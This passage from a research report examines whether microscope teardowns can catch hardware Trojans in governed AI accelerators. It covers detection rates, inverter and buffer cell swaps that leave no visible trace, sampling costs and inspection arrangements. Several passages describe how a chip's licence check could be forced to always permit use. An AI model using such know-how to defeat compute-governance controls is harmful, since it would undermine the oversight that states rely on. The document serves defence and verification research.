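| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. They also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, and they attribute 161 of those alarms to dust or debris. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells.

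A rate of 360 false alarms in 1.5 million cells is low, but on a large processor with a billion cells it would produce about 245,000. At one minute each, an analyst would need about two years of full-time work to check them. The area the team checked at 28 nm was also just under one square millimetre, while an accelerator die can be 800 square millimetres.

Another limitation of the experiment is that the team photographed only the layer with the cells, so a Trojan made entirely by rerouting wires in higher layers would not have shown up. Someone might use such a Trojan on a governed accelerator to connect the licence-check output to a permanent "yes". Finding it requires images of the metal layers too, which adds the work of delayering.

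### Cells that look the same

The three misses could have come from blurry images, which a better microscope would fix, or from the cells themselves. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out which. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and averaged 50 copies of each cell type, which removes most of the dirt and noise. Their software then checked whether another cell type fitted the picture better than the declared one.

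This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip because the software misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. The analysis needed little enough computing power to run on a laptop.

The method also scores how alike two cells are by the share of their vias that coincide. Pairs of cells with the same width but different functions scored an average of 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs at 28 nm scored 1, meaning their vias were in identical places. Four of those pairs consisted of an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

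Dorschel and colleagues showed what an attacker could do with such pairs. In a 28 nm design of Ibex, an open-source processor core, they swapped two cells between inverter and buffer. The swap needed no new wiring, and it made the circuit that decides whether a program may use protected resources always allow it. They did not manufacture the altered core, but their existing images of those cells showed that the swap would not have been visible under the microscope.

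A licence check also ends in a yes-or-no signal, so a similar swap could presumably defeat it. An inspector would probably catch a crude version by giving a working chip an invalid licence before taking the chip apart. A Trojan that waits for a rare trigger could pass that test, though it would need more altered cells.

Designers can avoid the identical pairs by excluding the nine cell types involved, which increased the 28 nm design's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble any legitimate cell in the design. Designers have to make this change before manufacture, so it does not help with accelerators already in use.

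Some changes would not show up in the images. For example, a factory can change what a few transistors do by altering their doping, which leaves the shapes in the picture the same. Special imaging can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult over a whole die. They also predict that cells will look more alike as processes shrink. They extrapolate this from a single 28 nm library, and published whole-chip comparisons seem to stop at that node, several generations behind current accelerators.

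### How many chips to destroy

The number of chips an inspector has to open depends on how many somebody altered. An 800 mm² accelerator takes up nearly a whole mask, so a change to its masks appears in every chip made with them, and fully imaging one chip can reveal it. If a layer is ruined in one chip, the inspector can image that layer in another.

A mask can hold many copies of a small chip. A separate security processor of 10 mm² might appear 80 times, so an attacker who changed only one copy would affect 1.25% of the output. A factory could also use a second set of masks for a few wafers, or someone could swap chips during shipping.

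Suppose that a fraction f of a large stock is altered. A randomly chosen chip is unaltered with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all unaltered with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1%, an inspector needs 299 chips for a 95% chance. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they cost about $9 million.

| Share of chips altered | Chips for a 95% chance | Cost of those chips | Chips for a 99% chance |
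|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $150,000 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million | 4,603 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the stock. A sample of 299 is 3% of 10,000 accelerators but 0.03% of a million, so inspection is much more affordable for a large programme.

Imaging may cost more than the chips themselves. The earlier estimate for an accelerator photographed with 5 nm pixels was 37 days per layer. At that rate, imaging just the transistor layer of 299 dies would keep 30 microscopes busy for a year. It would be cheaper to image a few chips completely, to catch changes in the masks, and only the security blocks on several hundred more. If those blocks covered one square millimetre per chip, one microscope could photograph their transistor layer on 299 chips in about two weeks, not counting preparation. This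 plan would miss a change outside those blocks that affected only a few chips.

The formula assumes that imaging always detects the alteration. If imaging detects it with probability d, f × d replaces f. With f at 1% and d at 50%, the inspector needs 598 chips, which cost about $18 million. This calculation still assumes that imaging misses alterations only by chance, so that sampling more chips can make up for the misses. If the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, d is zero and imaging will not detect the change however many chips the inspector samples.

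Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, there would be a 63% chance of sampling at least one. They also suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If one in ten were imaged, the chance of imaging a compromised device would fall to about 10%. With 10,000 compromised devices, it would be 63%, which might deter an attempt on that scale. Sampling is nearly useless against a thief who needs only one altered device to extract an AI model.

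A teardown can also help to check chips that are not taken apart. *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* (Kimura, Waite and colleagues, 2021) describes measuring a chip thoroughly before taking it apart. If the images then match the design, those measurements become a reference for testing other chips without damage. The normal variation between chips could still hide a very small Trojan.

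Checking a batch by teardown depends on the sample being random, because a manufacturer that picks the chips can pick ones that match the declared design. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on a forum run by the blockchain research group Flashbots, proposes registering every chip in a batch and using a public source of random numbers to choose which ones to destroy. The organisers could also secretly include some chips with known alterations to test whether the inspectors are actually examining them.

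The notes don't solve the problem of proving a finding after the chip has been dismantled. An inspector could falsely report a Trojan, and it may no longer be possible to prove which device the chip was. This is less serious for a change in the masks, because a second laboratory can open another unit and look in the same place. If only a few units were altered, the remains and images of one chip might be the only evidence.

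### Design files, back doors and firmware

A chip company may not want to give an inspector its most valuable design, and the Bochum data suggest that it could disclose much less. The design files released with *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner et al., 2022) contain only cell outlines with anonymous labels. These are enough to run the comparison, because the reference picture for each cell type comes from the chip itself. But the comparison would miss a change if the factory had altered every copy of a cell type in the same way, because the copies would still match one another. An independent reference from the cell library would solve this, though the library often belongs to the foundry, so the inspector may need the foundry's cooperation as well.

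An inspector also can't tell from anonymous outlines whether the declared circuit is really a licence check. To find out, the inspector has to connect the layout to the hardware description code in which engineers wrote the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists checking a scanned layout against such code as an open research problem.

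A perfect match proves only that the factory followed the design, which could itself contain a back door. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and argue that such weaknesses could be even harder to spot in physical defences. They suggest that rival states design the critical parts together and justify each choice to one another. This would take longer than adapting a commercial design, but it would also remove much of the secrecy problem, since all parties would already have the design file.

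A microscope cannot show what firmware a chip runs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the security processor might have to install a firmware update regularly, for example every three months, or else block the accelerator from running. A chip could therefore pass inspection and behave differently after its next update. Images can still help indirectly if the chip uses secure boot, which means it runs only firmware with a valid digital signature. If the key for checking signatures is part of the wiring, an inspector can read it from the images and confirm whose firmware the chip will accept. The parties then have to agree on who controls the signing key and review each version of the code before it is signed.

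### Who could act as the inspector

Petrie and colleagues proposed tamper-proof hardware partly because they thought it extremely difficult to find an inspector that all the major powers would trust. Their proposal does not entirely solve this problem, because somebody still has to check the hardware. But the inspector's task is easier, because the inspector can examine a standard chip design without seeing the AI models that each country runs.

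| Inspector | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Private teardown firm | Has equipment and experience with the newest processes | Works for the chipmakers' rivals and answers to one country's laws |
| National laboratory | Can handle its own country's secrets | Other countries have little reason to accept its word |
| Jointly run laboratory | Each side can watch the whole procedure | Nobody has built one for this purpose, and members may learn one another's secrets |

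A private firm could probably start checking chips soonest. But China has blacklisted TechInsights, the most experienced firm, so TechInsights couldn't serve an agreement that includes China unless China made an exception. A chip company would also hesitate to give its design file to a business that sells chip analyses to its competitors.

Governments already have some of the necessary skills. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the Bochum experiment. In the United States, the intelligence research agency IARPA has funded microscopes for checking chips in the supply chain, and researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have worked on comparing recovered layouts. A government could use these skills to reassure itself about imported accelerators. But if it accused a rival of cheating, the rival could dismiss the images as fabricated.

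For a jointly run system, Aarne and Petrie envision an international body that would have staff from each major bloc wherever the security processors are made. Chips from each production line would go to randomly assigned testing facilities, so a manufacturer could not send bad chips to a friendly laboratory. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) also call for neutral verification authorities, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection, which is consistent with the gaps in imaging.

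The most practical arrangement is probably for each side to examine its own randomly drawn chips in its own laboratory, with a joint team opening further samples when the results conflict. This works well for changes in the masks, since both laboratories should find the same thing, but badly for rare alterations, because only one side may have sampled an altered chip. Both sides also need the design file, which is another reason to keep the inspected part small and open.

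Other designs would rely less on inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors, made by rival blocs, in each device. The device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side would have to trust the other's chip, but both would have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. They say this might, for example, raise overhead from 5% to 10%. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system meant to work without any digital component that both sides must trust. It would rely on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring of the equipment. Inspectors would still have to examine its analogue parts, but those should be much easier to understand than a processor with billions of transistors.
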